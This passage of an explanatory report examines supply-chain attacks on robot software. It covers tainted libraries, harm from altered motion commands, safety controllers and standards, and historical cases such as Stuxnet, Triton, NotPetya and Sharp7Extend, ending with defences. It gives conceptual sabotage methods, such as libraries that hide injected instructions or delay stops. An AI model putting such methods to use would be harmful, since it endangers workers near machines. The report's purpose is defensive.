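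Deceiving people for longer takes much more preparation. For the Franka arm, Shen and colleagues needed a detailed simulation and a short recording of the real arm at rest, from which they copied its small vibrations. When they used the simulator's output without these refinements, three of the four checks caught it in 87% to 95% of attempts. Detailed simulations of popular research arms are easy to get, but the design of a commercial warehouse robot may be private. An attacker could buy one to study, or have the planted code record the robot's behavior and send the recordings back before doing anything else.

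## When false commands become physical harm

At 600 kg and 2 m/s, the warehouse robot has a kinetic energy of ½ × 600 × 2², or 1,200 joules. An 80 kg person who fell 1.5 m would land with about the same energy. If the robot hit an 80 kg person who was free to move, only about 140 joules would go into the impact, because the robot would push the person along at nearly its own speed. A person standing against a rack could not move away, and most of the 1,200 joules could go into crushing them.

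The robot needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop, where v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its braking rate. At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and a braking rate of 2 m/s², it travels 0.2 m before the brakes act and another 1 m while braking. The table shows how small changes in these values affect the stopping distance.

| Situation | Speed | Energy | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
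| Normal driving | 2 m/s | 1,200 J | 1.2 m |
| Stop command arrives 0.5 s late | 2 m/s | 1,200 J | 2.2 m |
| Planted code raises the speed | 3 m/s | 2,700 J | 2.55 m |
| Robot slows for a blind corner | 1 m/s | 300 J | 0.35 m |

Suppose a person is standing 2 m ahead of the robot, which normally stops 0.8 m short of them. If planted code delays the stop command by half a second, the robot is still moving at about 0.9 m/s when it reaches them.

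An attack that crushes someone's foot does damage that can't be undone, whereas a company can often restore lost files from a backup. Planted code can also act on many machines at once. Ordinary faults appear at different times, so the first accident gives the maker a chance to warn everyone else. Code that waited for a set date could make 2,000 robots in dozens of warehouses misbehave within the same second. Most of them would probably be in empty aisles, but if only one in a hundred had a person in its path, 20 people would be in danger at once, with no earlier accident to learn from.

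### A separate circuit that cuts the power

On a robot built to industrial safety standards, a false speed command should not by itself hurt anyone. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes the safety system of one transport robot. Safety-rated laser scanners connect to a safety controller, which cuts power to the motors if an object comes too close. The controller runs its own small program and does not need ROS, the detector or the planner. The emergency stop button normally acts through the same circuit.

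If a tainted library deleted a person from the warehouse robot's list of detected objects, the safety scanner would still detect something in its protective zone, and the controller would stop the robot. Any object in that zone triggers the stop, so the scanner doesn't have to recognise a person. The library also couldn't delay this stop by withholding the planner's stop command.

The zone has to be longer than the stopping distance, so at 2 m/s it must reach at least 1.2 m ahead, plus a margin. If planted code raised the speed to 3 m/s, that zone would be too short. The safety controller therefore also needs its own measurement of wheel speed, so that it can cut power above a limit or switch to a longer zone.

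A flaw in robots made by the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) shows the value of this separation. MiR had built more than 5,000 transport robots for factories, logistics centres and hospitals in over 60 countries, according to Idaho State University's *Vulnerabilities Leave Automated Mobile Robots Susceptible to Attack*. Two of the robots' connections to ROS required no password, and an attacker who reached them could take control of the robot. But MiR's *PSA-004* (2021) states that the flaw did not affect the emergency stop, which ran on a separate safety controller.

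### What the standards require

The warehouse robot's driving is covered by ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. The current edition includes autonomous mobile robots as an example of these trucks (ISO, 2023). The previous edition, as summarised by the testing company TÜV Rheinland, lists 27 safety functions and a minimum reliability for each. Brake control and the detection of people both need "performance level d", the second highest of five. At that level, a function's average chance of failing dangerously is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour.

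ISO 3691-4:2020 requires an automated truck to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person in its path. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) notes that the standard does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. The standard also sets no performance level for steering.

Robot arms have their own standard, ISO 10218, which has one part for robot makers and another for the integrators who install robots at a site. It would cover an arm mounted on the warehouse robot but not the robot's driving, which the first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, excludes. New editions of both parts came out in 2025, 14 years after the previous ones. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts clause by clause. The table lists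 the changes most relevant here.

| Subject | 2011 editions | 2025 editions |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of safety functions | Level d in general | Level d for most robots, level b for small, slow and weak ones |
| Safety settings | No specific rules | Checksums, and protection against unauthorised changes |
| Safety messages | No specific rules | Measures against corrupted or delayed messages |
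| Contact with people | Methods listed, without limits | Pressure and force limits for 29 regions of the body |
| Cybersecurity | Not mentioned | A threat assessment, and protective measures where a threat could affect safety |

The robot itself must now have more than 20 safety functions, up from a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. They include limits on speed and on stopping time and distance. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, says the new series also treats an ordinary stop as a safety function. An arm that meets this requirement should be much harder to attack by delaying its stop command. The contact limits distinguish between clamping a person in place and only pushing them, for the same reason that a collision against a rack is worse than one in an open aisle.

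According to ISO's summary, the cybersecurity requirements apply only as far as cybersecurity affects the robot's safety, so a library that secretly copied camera pictures might fall outside them. If the threat assessment shows a danger to people, the maker has to secure the robot's connections, for example with user logins and encryption. These measures keep unauthorized users out, but a tainted library arrives in an update that the maker has approved.

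Checksums have a similar limit. They show that a setting has changed, but an attacker who can change it may also be able to produce a matching checksum. The 2025 edition also does not apply to robots made before its publication in February of that year, so many arms already in factories will keep running under the 2011 rules, which did not mention cybersecurity.

### Safety controllers within an attacker's reach

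The separation fails if the main computer can rewrite the safety controller's program. On the same day in May 2021 that MiR reported the open ROS connections, it published a second, more worrying notice. Robots shipped before June 2020 came with a default password on the safety controller. Anyone with access to the robot's internal network could use that password to disable the emergency stop, according to Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-007* (2021). Later robots got unique passwords, but owners of older ones had to change the password themselves.

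Researchers had already demonstrated the attack on a transport robot that could carry 250 kg. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* reports that the attack could disable both the safety scanners and the emergency stop. The robot would still navigate normally, so the change would be hard to notice before an accident, according to NVD's *CVE-2020-10276*.

The researchers entered through the robot's Wi-Fi, so they had to be nearby. A tainted library in the navigation software would already be running inside the robot. If the main computer could reach the safety controller over the internal network, an attacker anywhere in the world could use the planted code to try the same change on every robot with the default password.

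Attackers have also targeted a safety controller outside the laboratory. In August 2017, the Triton malware interfered with a Schneider Electric safety system at a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. The system was designed to shut the plant down if conditions became dangerous.

*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the intruders had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. They then tried to reprogram its controllers, but the controllers' code failed an internal check, which triggered a safe shutdown of the process. Nobody was hurt, although the company lost production. MITRE ATT&CK's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack* attributes the shutdown to a problem in the malware. The outcome therefore depended partly on the controllers' design and partly on the attackers' mistake,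 and more careful malware might have gone unnoticed.

An indictment that the US Department of Justice made public in March 2022 charged a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute over the attack. Prosecutors said the malware was meant to disable the safety systems, which would have let the attackers damage the refinery and injure people nearby. They also alleged unsuccessful attempts against US companies in 2018, as TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks* reports.

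Triton was not a supply-chain attack, and it took far more effort than most criminals would put into attacking a warehouse. The security company Dragos judged at the time that the malware was built for its target and posed little immediate threat to Schneider's other customers. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) also found that the malware did not rely on an inherent weakness in the product, but Jeffries and colleagues describe a previously unknown flaw in the controller's built-in software. Either way, the attack shows that separation and certification do not guarantee that a safety controller is secure.

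The refinery had also made the attack easier by not properly isolating its safety network and by leaving the controllers in a state where they would accept new programs. The specialists who maintained the system first treated the shutdowns as a technical fault, and the company called in security experts only after several failures.

### Harmful movements within the limits

A safety controller enforces only the limits it was given, even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the controller allows the warehouse robot to drive at up to 2 m/s, but the site's traffic rules, which are part of the planner's software, make it slow to 1 m/s at a blind corner. If planted code ignores those rules, the robot takes the corner at 2 m/s and the safety controller does not stop it.

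A worker then steps out from behind a rack, 0.8 m in front of the robot. At 1 m/s the robot would have stopped in 0.35 m. At 2 m/s the scanner detects the worker and the controller brakes immediately, but the robot still hits them at about 1.3 m/s, even though every part of the safety system has worked correctly. The maker could prevent this by putting the corner limit into the safety controller as well, but the controller would then need a reliable way to determine the robot's position.

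A permitted movement can be dangerous if it happens at the wrong time. An arm might open its gripper a second early and drop a heavy part, or a lifting platform might come down while someone is reaching underneath it. In both cases, the speed and position could be within the limits. A safety controller can detect a person who is too close, but it usually cannot check whether the task calls for that movement at that moment.

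An attacker could also exploit steering. ISO 3691-4 sets no performance level for it, so a maker may leave steering entirely to the main computer. The scanners would still stop the robot for a person in their zone, but perhaps not for a glass door or an overhanging shelf outside that zone.

Some movements also require the robot to suspend part of its protection. To dock with a conveyor, for instance, it has to get closer to an object than the scanners would normally allow. According to TÜV Rheinland, the standard sets conditions for this, including a speed limit of 0.3 m/s in one such case. At that speed the 600 kg robot has only 27 joules of kinetic energy and stops in about 5 cm. The limit gives good protection if the safety controller enforces it, but much less if the main software can falsely signal to the controller that the robot is docking.

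### Machines that cannot safely stop

Cutting the power works for the warehouse robot because a wheeled machine with its brakes on stays where it is, but a drone without power falls. A 5 kg drone falling from 30 m hits the ground with nearly 1,500 joules of kinetic energy (ignoring air resistance), more than the moving warehouse robot has. Drones can hover, land or fly home instead, but all of these need motors, sensors and working flight software. If the tainted library is in that software, the drone's emergency response may depend on the same program that caused the problem.

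Immediately stopping a surgical robot that is holding an instrument inside a patient prevents a wild movement, but the surgeon still needs a way to withdraw the instrument and continue by hand. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) compares surgical and industrial robots, which have similar control systems, and warns that a mechanism for halting an entire compromised system would create new problems. For example, an attacker could trigger the halt on purpose.

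Walking humanoids have the same difficulty in a warehouse or factory. They balance by constantly adjusting their joints, so a humanoid that loses power mid-step falls over. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article by an industry supplier, argues that the fall could be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Kneeling or sitting down first would be safer, but it takes a second or two of coordinated movement, which is much harder for a small separate controller to manage than cutting the power.

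Industrial standards do not yet fully cover humanoids. According to BSI, the British standards body, the truck standard excludes self-balancing robots and ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around. ISO's planned standard for self-balancing robots in workplaces, ISO 25785-1, is still a committee draft. Novanta, a supplier taking part in the work, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so the finished standard is unlikely before mid-2028. Until then, the simplest protection is to keep people out of the area a humanoid could fall into.

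### Research and home robots

Many small robots have no certified safety controller, and some don't need one. A TurtleBot3 weighs between 1 and 2 kg and moves at around 0.2 m/s, so it could hardly injure anyone. Others are heavy or fast enough to do damage, like the QCar2, which crashed at high speed after a false throttle command.

A stop button on such a robot may not stop it. If the button sends a message to the main computer, which then orders the motors to stop, planted code on that computer can ignore the message. A button that physically disconnects the motors avoids this weakness, but a walking robot can fall when its motors lose power.

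ISO 10218 excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach, and the draft for self-balancing robots covers only workplaces. ISO 13482 covers robots outside industry. A home lacks many of the protections that a warehouse can add, such as marked lanes, trained staff and a rule that keeps children out.

### How much a safety controller is worth

Safety engineers and security researchers can look at the same robot and reach different conclusions. Safety engineers mainly ask how often a protective function will fail by chance. Across a fleet of 2,000 robots that each run for 5,000 hours a year, a given function at performance level d would fail dangerously between one and ten times a year, usually with nobody in the way. In this view, the cause of a false command hardly matters, because a scanner that stops the robot after a programming error will also stop it after an attack.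 The open ROS connections on MiR's robots support that argument.

Safety engineers also have good reason to be wary of frequent security updates. *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) quotes a rule from the arm maker Universal Robots that any change to a safety parameter makes the whole robot count as new, so the owner has to repeat the risk assessment and the approval. Monthly changes to safety controllers could also introduce faults into the part of the robot that people most need to trust.

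Security researchers reply that the calculation covers only failures that happen by chance. An attacker who can reprogram the controllers can make all 2,000 fail at once, whatever their performance level. *RHM 0.4* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2022), a manual on robot hacking, therefore argues that a robot without security cannot be safe. It says manufacturers pass known flaws on to their customers and take several years, on average, to fix them. *Industrial robot ransomware* makes a similar criticism and uses Universal Robots' own rule against the company. It argues that if a robot counts as new after one parameter changes, an intruder who changes that parameter leaves people working beside a machine that nobody has approved.

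The security researchers have the better argument where the main computer can reprogram the safety controller. MiR's default password and Triton both show that reliability figures mean little in that situation. Where the main computer can't reprogram the controller, the safety engineers' calculation largely holds, and an attacker can still cause harm, but only with movements inside the controller's limits. A key switch on the robot that someone must turn before the controller accepts a new program would address much of both groups' concern. But a technician would have to walk to every robot in the fleet to change a single setting.

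## Earlier attacks through the software of physical machines

Attackers have reached physical machines through trusted software several times since 2010, although none of the known cases involved a compromised ROS library. Five of these cases are similar enough to such an attack to be worth comparing.

| Case | Way in | Known reach | Effect on machines | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | A false library between Siemens engineering software and the controllers | About 100,000 computers | Broken centrifuges at one Iranian plant | Slowing Iran's nuclear programme |
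| MESA Imaging, 2013 | A tainted installer on the camera maker's website | Unknown | None known | Spying |
| NotPetya, 2017 | A malicious update to Ukrainian accounting software | Computers in 65 countries | Ports and factories stopped | Disrupting Ukraine |
| "1001" drone firmware, 2025 | A break-in at the update servers | Service centres for about 200,000 drones | Updates stopped | Probably hindering Russian forces |
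| Sharp7Extend, exposed in 2025 | A lookalike of an open-source library | Some part of 9,488 downloads | None confirmed | Unknown |

### Stuxnet's substitute library

Stuxnet, which a Belarusian antivirus company found in June 2010, was the first malware discovered that was made for industrial controllers, according to Dragos' *Understanding ICS Malware*. An industrial controller is a rugged computer that switches and regulates machinery. Siemens controllers ran the centrifuges at the uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, Iran. Engineers wrote the controllers' programs on Windows computers in Siemens' Step 7 software, which used a library to send programs to the controllers and read them back.

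Stuxnet replaced a Step 7 library with its own and kept the original under another name. The false library passed most requests on to the original, so Step 7 went on working. But when an engineer loaded a program onto a controller that matched the target, the false library added instructions that changed the speed of the centrifuges. When the engineer read the program back to check it, the library left those instructions out.

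Stuxnet spread through USB sticks, local networks and Step 7 project files. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The earliest known victims were five Iranian organisations, several of which worked in industrial automation and may have carried the malware into the Natanz enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the attack may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges there. Nobody has reported physical damage elsewhere, because the added instructions ran only on controllers with particular equipment attached. Press reports attributed the attack to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially confirmed this.

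Step 7's library was not open source and Stuxnet did not spread through a public package index, so the attackers had to reach each computer another way. A compromised library in a robot's motor control software would be easier to deliver and would occupy much the same position. It could alter both the commands sent to the machine and the reports sent back, as the malicious code did in the Franka arm experiment.

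Attackers still get industrial software to load fake libraries. In autumn 2026, Siemens' *News* reported that attackers were exploiting a flaw that allowed this in Siemens Software Center. Siemens had fixed the flaw by 15 October and said it knew of no breach of its update channels.

### A camera library on its maker's website

MESA Imaging, a Swiss company, made the SwissRanger 3D cameras, which measure the distance to each point in the picture. For six weeks in June and July 2013, its website offered an installer for the cameras' library that also installed Sysmain, a program for controlling the computer remotely. Netresec's *Full Disclosure of Havex Trojans* names the company as the first known victim of this kind in a campaign by the Dragonfly group. The campaign is usually called Havex, after its main malware, which is a different program from Sysmain.

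Some ROS packages used this library. ROS Wiki's *swissranger_camera* describes a driver built on it, and a second camera package, from the Fuerte distribution, included the library in ROS source code. A beginner's tutorial, ROS Wiki's *Download and install swissranger_camera*, sent users to MESA's download page, so they got the library without a ROS build farm check or a ROS signature.

But the tutorial told them to download the Linux version, and the only file known to be tainted was the Windows installer. There is no evidence that the attack reached a ROS robot. Users of MRPT, another open-source robotics toolkit, may have been at greater risk, because its documentation pointed to the same page and MRPT also runs on Windows.

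The library later became hard to find. MESA's new owners discontinued the cameras, the download links broke, and support staff told one ROS user that they could not help. In the forum thread *Swiss Ranger 4000*, the user asked strangers for a copy. The user would have had no official version to compare it with.

Dragonfly used the same method on two makers of remote-maintenance products. In January 2014 it placed an infected installer on the website of eWON, a Belgian company, where people downloaded it 250 times in ten days. The malware could steal the login for a service that gave engineers remote access to customers' machines. In April, three programs from the German company MB Connect Line carried malware for a week. ICS-CERT's *ICS Focused Malware*, a US government alert from that summer, warned that such downloads could give attackers access to networks that ran critical infrastructure.

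Havex is not known to have been used for sabotage. One of its components searched networks for industrial equipment, which suggests that the attackers were gathering information. US prosecutors charged three officers of Russia's FSB intelligence service over the campaign in an indictment made public in 2022. They alleged that the campaign had put malware on more than 17,000 devices and that this access would have let Russia cause damage later.

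### Factories stopped by accounting software

NotPetya did far more physical and economic damage than Havex, although it contained no code aimed at physical machines. According to the US and British governments, Russian military intelligence broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, the tax software that most Ukrainian businesses used. The attackers hid a back door in its updates and used it on 27 June 2017 to release malware that made Windows computers unusable. The malware spread by itself through company networks, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the files.

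Any multinational company with an office in Ukraine could be hit everywhere it operated. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its cranes still worked, but staff at 17 of its 76 port terminals had lost the software they used to look up what was in each container and where it should go. The drug maker Merck had to stop some of its production. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

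A warehouse could lose the use of its robots in the same way. If malware wiped the server that assigns orders, the robots would be undamaged but idle. Whoever planted the code wouldn't need to know anything about topics, speed limits or safety controllers.

### The drone firmware servers

Russian developers produce "1001", replacement firmware (built-in software) for some drones made by the Chinese company DJI. It removes the manufacturer's flight limits and makes the drones harder to mislead with false GPS signals, which suits them to military use in Ukraine. The public can't download it. Service centres install it from laptops that receive it from a remote server.

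In July 2025 somebody broke into the servers for Russian firmware that repurposes civilian drones, showed false messages on operators' laptops and then disabled the system, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The firmware's developers had claimed in March that about 200,000 drones had received it. They said the attack had not altered the firmware and the risk of malicious code was extremely low, but they still told operators to disconnect the laptops.

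No outsider seems to have checked that statement, and the developers had a reason to reassure the soldiers who flew the drones. The attackers' behaviour gives it some support, because putting messages on the screens would have been a poor way to protect a secret change to the firmware. The known effect was on the supply of modified drones, since service centres could not convert more of them until the system was back. Nobody claimed responsibility for the attack.

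The servers served the same purpose as a robot maker's update service. Whether the intruders could have sent out malicious firmware depends on whether the developers used a signing key and where they kept it, which the developers have not disclosed.

### A lookalike library for industrial controllers

Sharp7Extend is the closest known case to a tainted robot library, because its author took Sharp7, an open-source library for controlling machines, and added code that interfered with the control. Sharp7 lets programs written in C# exchange data with Siemens S7 controllers. A warehouse might use such a program to start a conveyor once a robot has docked. Someone with the alias "shanhai666" published Sharp7Extend, whose name suggests Sharp7 with extra features, on NuGet, the public package index where C# developers get most of their libraries.

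Kush Pandya's *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (2025), written for the security company Socket, described Sharp7Extend and eight packages for working with databases. All nine worked as advertised. Sharp7Extend contained a complete, unaltered copy of Sharp7, and the same account had published three harmless packages, so a developer who tried the library or looked up its author would have found working code. Sharp7Extend was last updated on 14 August 2024, according to Siemens (2025), and that version had been available for almost 15 months when Socket reported it to NuGet. NuGet has since removed it, as Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting sharp7extend package, versions [0,]* (2025) confirms.

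The package could do harm in two ways. One was to end the whole program, without an error message, when it began an exchange with a controller. The code drew a random whole number and ended the program if the number was above 80. Pandya puts the chance at 20%, but Microsoft's *Random.Next Method (Int32, Int32)* explains that the function used never returns its upper limit, in this case 100. It therefore draws from 1 to 99, and 19 of those 99 numbers are above 80. The chance of a crash is p = 19/99, or 19.2%, and the average number of exchanges up to and including the crash is

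1/p = 99/19 ≈ 5.2.

At ten exchanges a minute, the program would run for about 31 seconds on average. It would have a 12% chance of lasting a minute and about one chance in 42,000 of lasting five minutes.

This assumes that every exchange runs the crash code. The package put that code in a function it added to Sharp7, and in C# an added function of this type runs only when something calls it. A developer who switched to Sharp7Extend but kept using the original functions might have had no crashes, unless another part of the package called the new one.

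The other kind of harm began 30 to 90 minutes after the program started and affected writes, the messages that change a value in the controller, such as a conveyor's speed. In the code Pandya published, a function receives a number and returns either that number or zero. By the same arithmetic as before, it returns zero 81% of the time. Pandya interprets this to mean that about 80% of writes silently fail, so the program reports a new conveyor speed that the controller never receives.

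Another possible reading is that the package replaced the result of a write only after the write had taken place. The number is called "res", presumably for "result", and in Sharp7 a result of zero means that there were no errors, according to Snap7's *Project overview*. On this reading, successful writes would be unaffected and most real errors would look like successes, which would be dangerous on an unreliable network, but much less so than losing four commands in five. The published code doesn't include the place where the package used this function, so it doesn't show which reading is right. Siemens investigated separately and found that the package could cause writes to fail silently, which favours Pandya's reading but doesn't quite rule out the other.

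The two kinds of sabotage also interfered with each other. Each restart of the program began a new delay of at least 30 minutes, and a program that ran the crash code ten times a minute had practically no chance of running that long without crashing. To have an even chance, it could run the crash code at most three times in the half hour. Pandya describes systems with both problems at once, but that could happen only in a program that seldom ran the crash code, such as one that ran it on connecting and then stayed connected all day.

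### Faults that look like bad hardware

Technicians expect a loose plug, a worn cable or electrical interference to cause intermittent failures. If the conveyor program keeps crashing and a technician replaces the network cable, there is a 34% chance that the next five exchanges will all work, which would make the old cable look like the cause. When the crashes return, the technician may move on to the network switch and then the controller. The faulty writes would be even more confusing, because restarting the program would stop them for at least half an hour.

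Ullrich (2025) similarly said in *SANS Stormcast Monday, November 10th, 2025*, an episode of a daily security podcast, that an intermittent fault is harder to reproduce and may look like a failing device, and that a delay of 30 to 90 minutes is long enough to get past a quick test before installation.

Pandya argues that the delays and the randomness make such an attack nearly impossible to trace. That is more convincing for the database packages, some of which were set to start crashing programs only in 2027 or 2028, when the developer who chose them might have left the company. Sharp7Extend could crash a program from the first minute, and crashes that happen twice a minute are hardly intermittent. If they started on the day someone installed a new package, the package would be an early suspect.

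Siemens found that the package affected only other companies' software, not the controller's own, so the controller itself would have kept running. Pandya lists safety systems failing to engage as a possible effect, but that would require a plant to trigger its safety functions from an ordinary PC program, which a separate safety controller is meant to make unnecessary.

### The search for victims

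The nine packages had 9,488 downloads in total. Pandya gives no figure for Sharp7Extend alone, and the average of about 1,050 per package is a poor guide to any one of them. Ecosyste.ms' *nuget.org "sharp7" keyword* lists about 125,000 downloads of the real Sharp7. Download counts for obscure packages also tend to include downloads by security scanners and automatic copies of the index, so very few factories, or none, may have run Sharp7Extend.

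Nobody has publicly confirmed a victim. Siemens could say only that the danger applied to "yet unknown" software that included the packages. Snyk's entry rates the package as "Attacked" but names no affected company. An affected company might not know it was attacked if it replaced cables and then abandoned the program.

A Mastodon user, mayahustle (2025), doubted that this was a supply-chain attack, or at least an effective one. No real project had been altered, few people used the packages, and it was unclear why anyone who already had Sharp7 would switch. The code also sent nothing back, so its author could not tell whether it had worked. mayahustle thought the code might have been security research and had low confidence that the intent was malicious.

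The criticisms of the lure and the small number of users are fair. The lack of a connection back to the attacker is weaker evidence, because sabotage does not need one. Research also seems an unlikely explanation. Xu and colleagues limited their test packages to their own robot, whereas Sharp7Extend could act on anyone's machine, and no researcher has come forward. According to Pandya, the author also used different names in the packages' descriptions and forged a signature. Dragos calls software industrial malware only if it can deal with industrial systems, can harm them, and was made with malicious intent. Sharp7Extend clearly meets the first two conditions and probably meets the third, but the author's motive is still unknown.

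### Money, credentials and sabotage

Most of the well-known attacks on open-source software in 2025 and 2026 were meant to obtain credentials or money. The malicious code in tj-actions and Trivy collected credentials, as did the Shai-Hulud worms. A month after Sharp7Extend, Socket exposed another NuGet lookalike, which Boychenko found stole from cryptocurrency wallets (*Malicious NuGet Package Typosquats Popular .NET Tracing Library to Steal Wallet Passwords*, 2025). Ullrich said that nearly all the attacks on developers he had seen until then targeted people who worked with cryptocurrency, and that Sharp7Extend was different because it offered no simple way to make money.

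Attackers have less incentive to sabotage robots than to steal passwords, which is a good reason not to expect a wave of robot sabotage soon. A thief can use or sell a stolen password the same day, but crashing a robot into a rack earns the attacker nothing. The crash also prompts an investigation that may uncover the malicious code. Unlike password theft, sabotage also requires the attacker to learn how the robot behaves.

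The pattern may be slightly misleading, because theft is usually discovered sooner than sabotage code set to run on a later date. Some attackers also make money by stopping machines. Ransomware gangs already extort manufacturers, who lose money every hour a production line is stopped, and a company with 2,000 frozen robots would be under similar pressure to pay.

Governments may carry out attacks without expecting a profit. States were almost certainly behind Stuxnet and NotPetya, and US prosecutors say a state was also behind the Triton attack. Such operations are few but include the most destructive on record. Individuals can also have political motives. In March 2022 the maintainer of node-ipc, a JavaScript library, protested the invasion of Ukraine by releasing a version that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. Military use of robots and drones could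 easily provoke similar sabotage.

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned in August that attackers were using AI to write tools that read and change data in Siemens controllers, including safety models. The tools use snap7, the open-source library that Sharp7 is derived from. The agencies think the attackers are mostly exploring and preparing for later disruption. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026) adds that a coordinated attack hit control systems at more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. Researchers suspect a group linked to Iran.

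These attackers use snap7 as a tool and have not tampered with it. They look for controllers that anyone can reach from the internet, often with default passwords. The warning is strong evidence that people want to disrupt machines, but it also suggests why they might not bother to compromise a library. With so many controllers exposed, attacking them directly is easier than planting code in somebody's package and waiting for it to spread. That could change for targets behind a good firewall, where an ordinary software update may be one of the few things that still gets in.

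Stolen access may eventually be used for something the first thief didn't intend. Emotet began in 2014 as malware for robbing bank accounts. Its operators later let other criminals use the infected computers, and some of those customers installed ransomware. Credentials stolen from a robot maker could change hands in the same way, although no case of this has become public. The thief might want only the maker's cloud account and not know what the key for signing fleet updates does, but a later buyer might know how to use it.

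In the next few years, robot companies are therefore much more likely to have passwords stolen through a compromised library than to have their robots sabotaged through one. But a company whose update key has been stolen should replace it, even if the thief seemed to want only cryptocurrency.

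## Keeping tainted code out

Each defence against tainted code checks one thing, such as who approved a change or how long a release has been public, and does little against an attacker who gets in another way. The maker of the warehouse robot can set up some defences itself, including pinning library versions and waiting before adopting new releases. It depends on the maintainers of its libraries for others, such as reviewing changes and publishing releases safely.

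### Review by a second maintainer

A project can require someone other than the author to approve every change to its source code. If the repository enforces this rule, an attacker who steals one maintainer's access token can't change the code alone. A malicious contributor who has gained one maintainer's trust also has to get another person to approve the change.

The review rule would have made the XZ attack harder but might not have stopped it. A reviewer would have seen two new sample files of the kind a compression library needs for its tests. The step that activated them was only in the release archive, so someone reviewing the public source would not have seen it. Source review also misses tampering on the build server. A project with a single maintainer has nobody to do the review, and if it looks for a second maintainer, a patient attacker could fill the role.

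### Short-lived publishing credentials

Many maintainers publish with a token that is saved on a laptop or build server and stays valid until someone revokes it. Datadog's *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* warns that most of these tokens give access to far more than one release of one package, so a single leaked token can do a lot of damage.

PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishing, lets maintainers publish packages without a stored token. The maintainer tells PyPI which repository and which automated job may publish the package. When that job runs, GitHub confirms its identity, and PyPI gives it a credential that expires within minutes. An attacker who copies the maintainer's files the next day therefore won't find a working credential for publishing the package.

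This would have blocked the use of stolen tokens against LiteLLM and Telnyx, and PyPI reports that both projects have since adopted it. A project also has to cancel its old tokens, which Ultralytics had failed to do.

The attack of 11 May 2026 on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, showed that attackers can steal even short-lived credentials. An outsider submitted a code change that left malicious code in a cache, which the project's release job later used. The malicious code ran inside that job and took its credential. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes without stealing a stored npm token.

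From June 2026, GitHub no longer lets jobs that outsiders can trigger write to the shared cache, which would have blocked this route and the similar one into Ultralytics. Since May, npm, which GitHub owns, has also let projects hold each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. That check is optional, and it depends on the maintainer noticing something wrong with a release whose source code looks clean.

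### Provenance records

Provenance records link a package to its source code and build process. Sigstore, a free public service, helps projects sign these records and keeps a public log of the signatures. SLSA, a framework for secure builds, defines levels of assurance. At Build Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and from the signing key.

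If installers rejected packages without a record from the project's usual automated release job, a stolen token would be much less useful, because a thief uploading from a laptop could not produce that record. The same check could have exposed the XZ release archive, which contained a hidden step that an automated job working only from the public repository could not have added.

The malicious TanStack packages had valid build records, which correctly named the TanStack repository and its release job because the malicious code had run inside that job. A user who checked for the expected source and builder would have accepted the packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that npm's built-in records reach only Level 2, although some reports described these as Level 3.

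A SLSA Level 3 build service must prevent one build from tampering with another's cache, so it would have blocked this route. SLSA's developers favour their own framework, but this conclusion follows from the isolation rule. They also acknowledge that projects on GitHub currently reach Level 3 by using a shared set of build steps, so the projects' users must trust whoever controls those steps.

A much simpler check could have caught the attack by alerting the maintainers to any release from a failed job. Both jobs that released the malicious packages failed because the malware had broken the project's tests, so an alert could have reached the maintainers within minutes. Instead, they heard about the attack from outside researchers, who found it within about 20 minutes.

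Worm releases with valid build records appeared again in August 2026. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes one that could republish itself on three package indexes. In an analysis of a worm called ChainDrop, Harness points out that such records were accurate because the authorised build system had produced the packages, but the malicious input had entered before the build began. SLSA now has separate levels for source code, which can record whether a change went through the required review. A robot maker could insist on both kinds of record, although few of its libraries are likely to offer them yet.

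### Independent rebuilds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (2026) presents this as a way to check that a downloaded package matches its published source. Several organisations can compile the package on their own servers and compare the results. If an attacker has tampered with one server, its file will differ from the others.

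This would have exposed the first malicious Ultralytics release, whose source on GitHub was clean. It would also have let Open Robotics check for altered ROS packages after the 2019 break-in.

Comparing independent builds does not reveal malicious code in the source that everyone compiles. In the XZ attack, Linux distributions compiled the release archive, so anyone rebuilding from it would have reproduced the back door exactly. The comparison also fails if all the rebuilders use the same tainted compiler.

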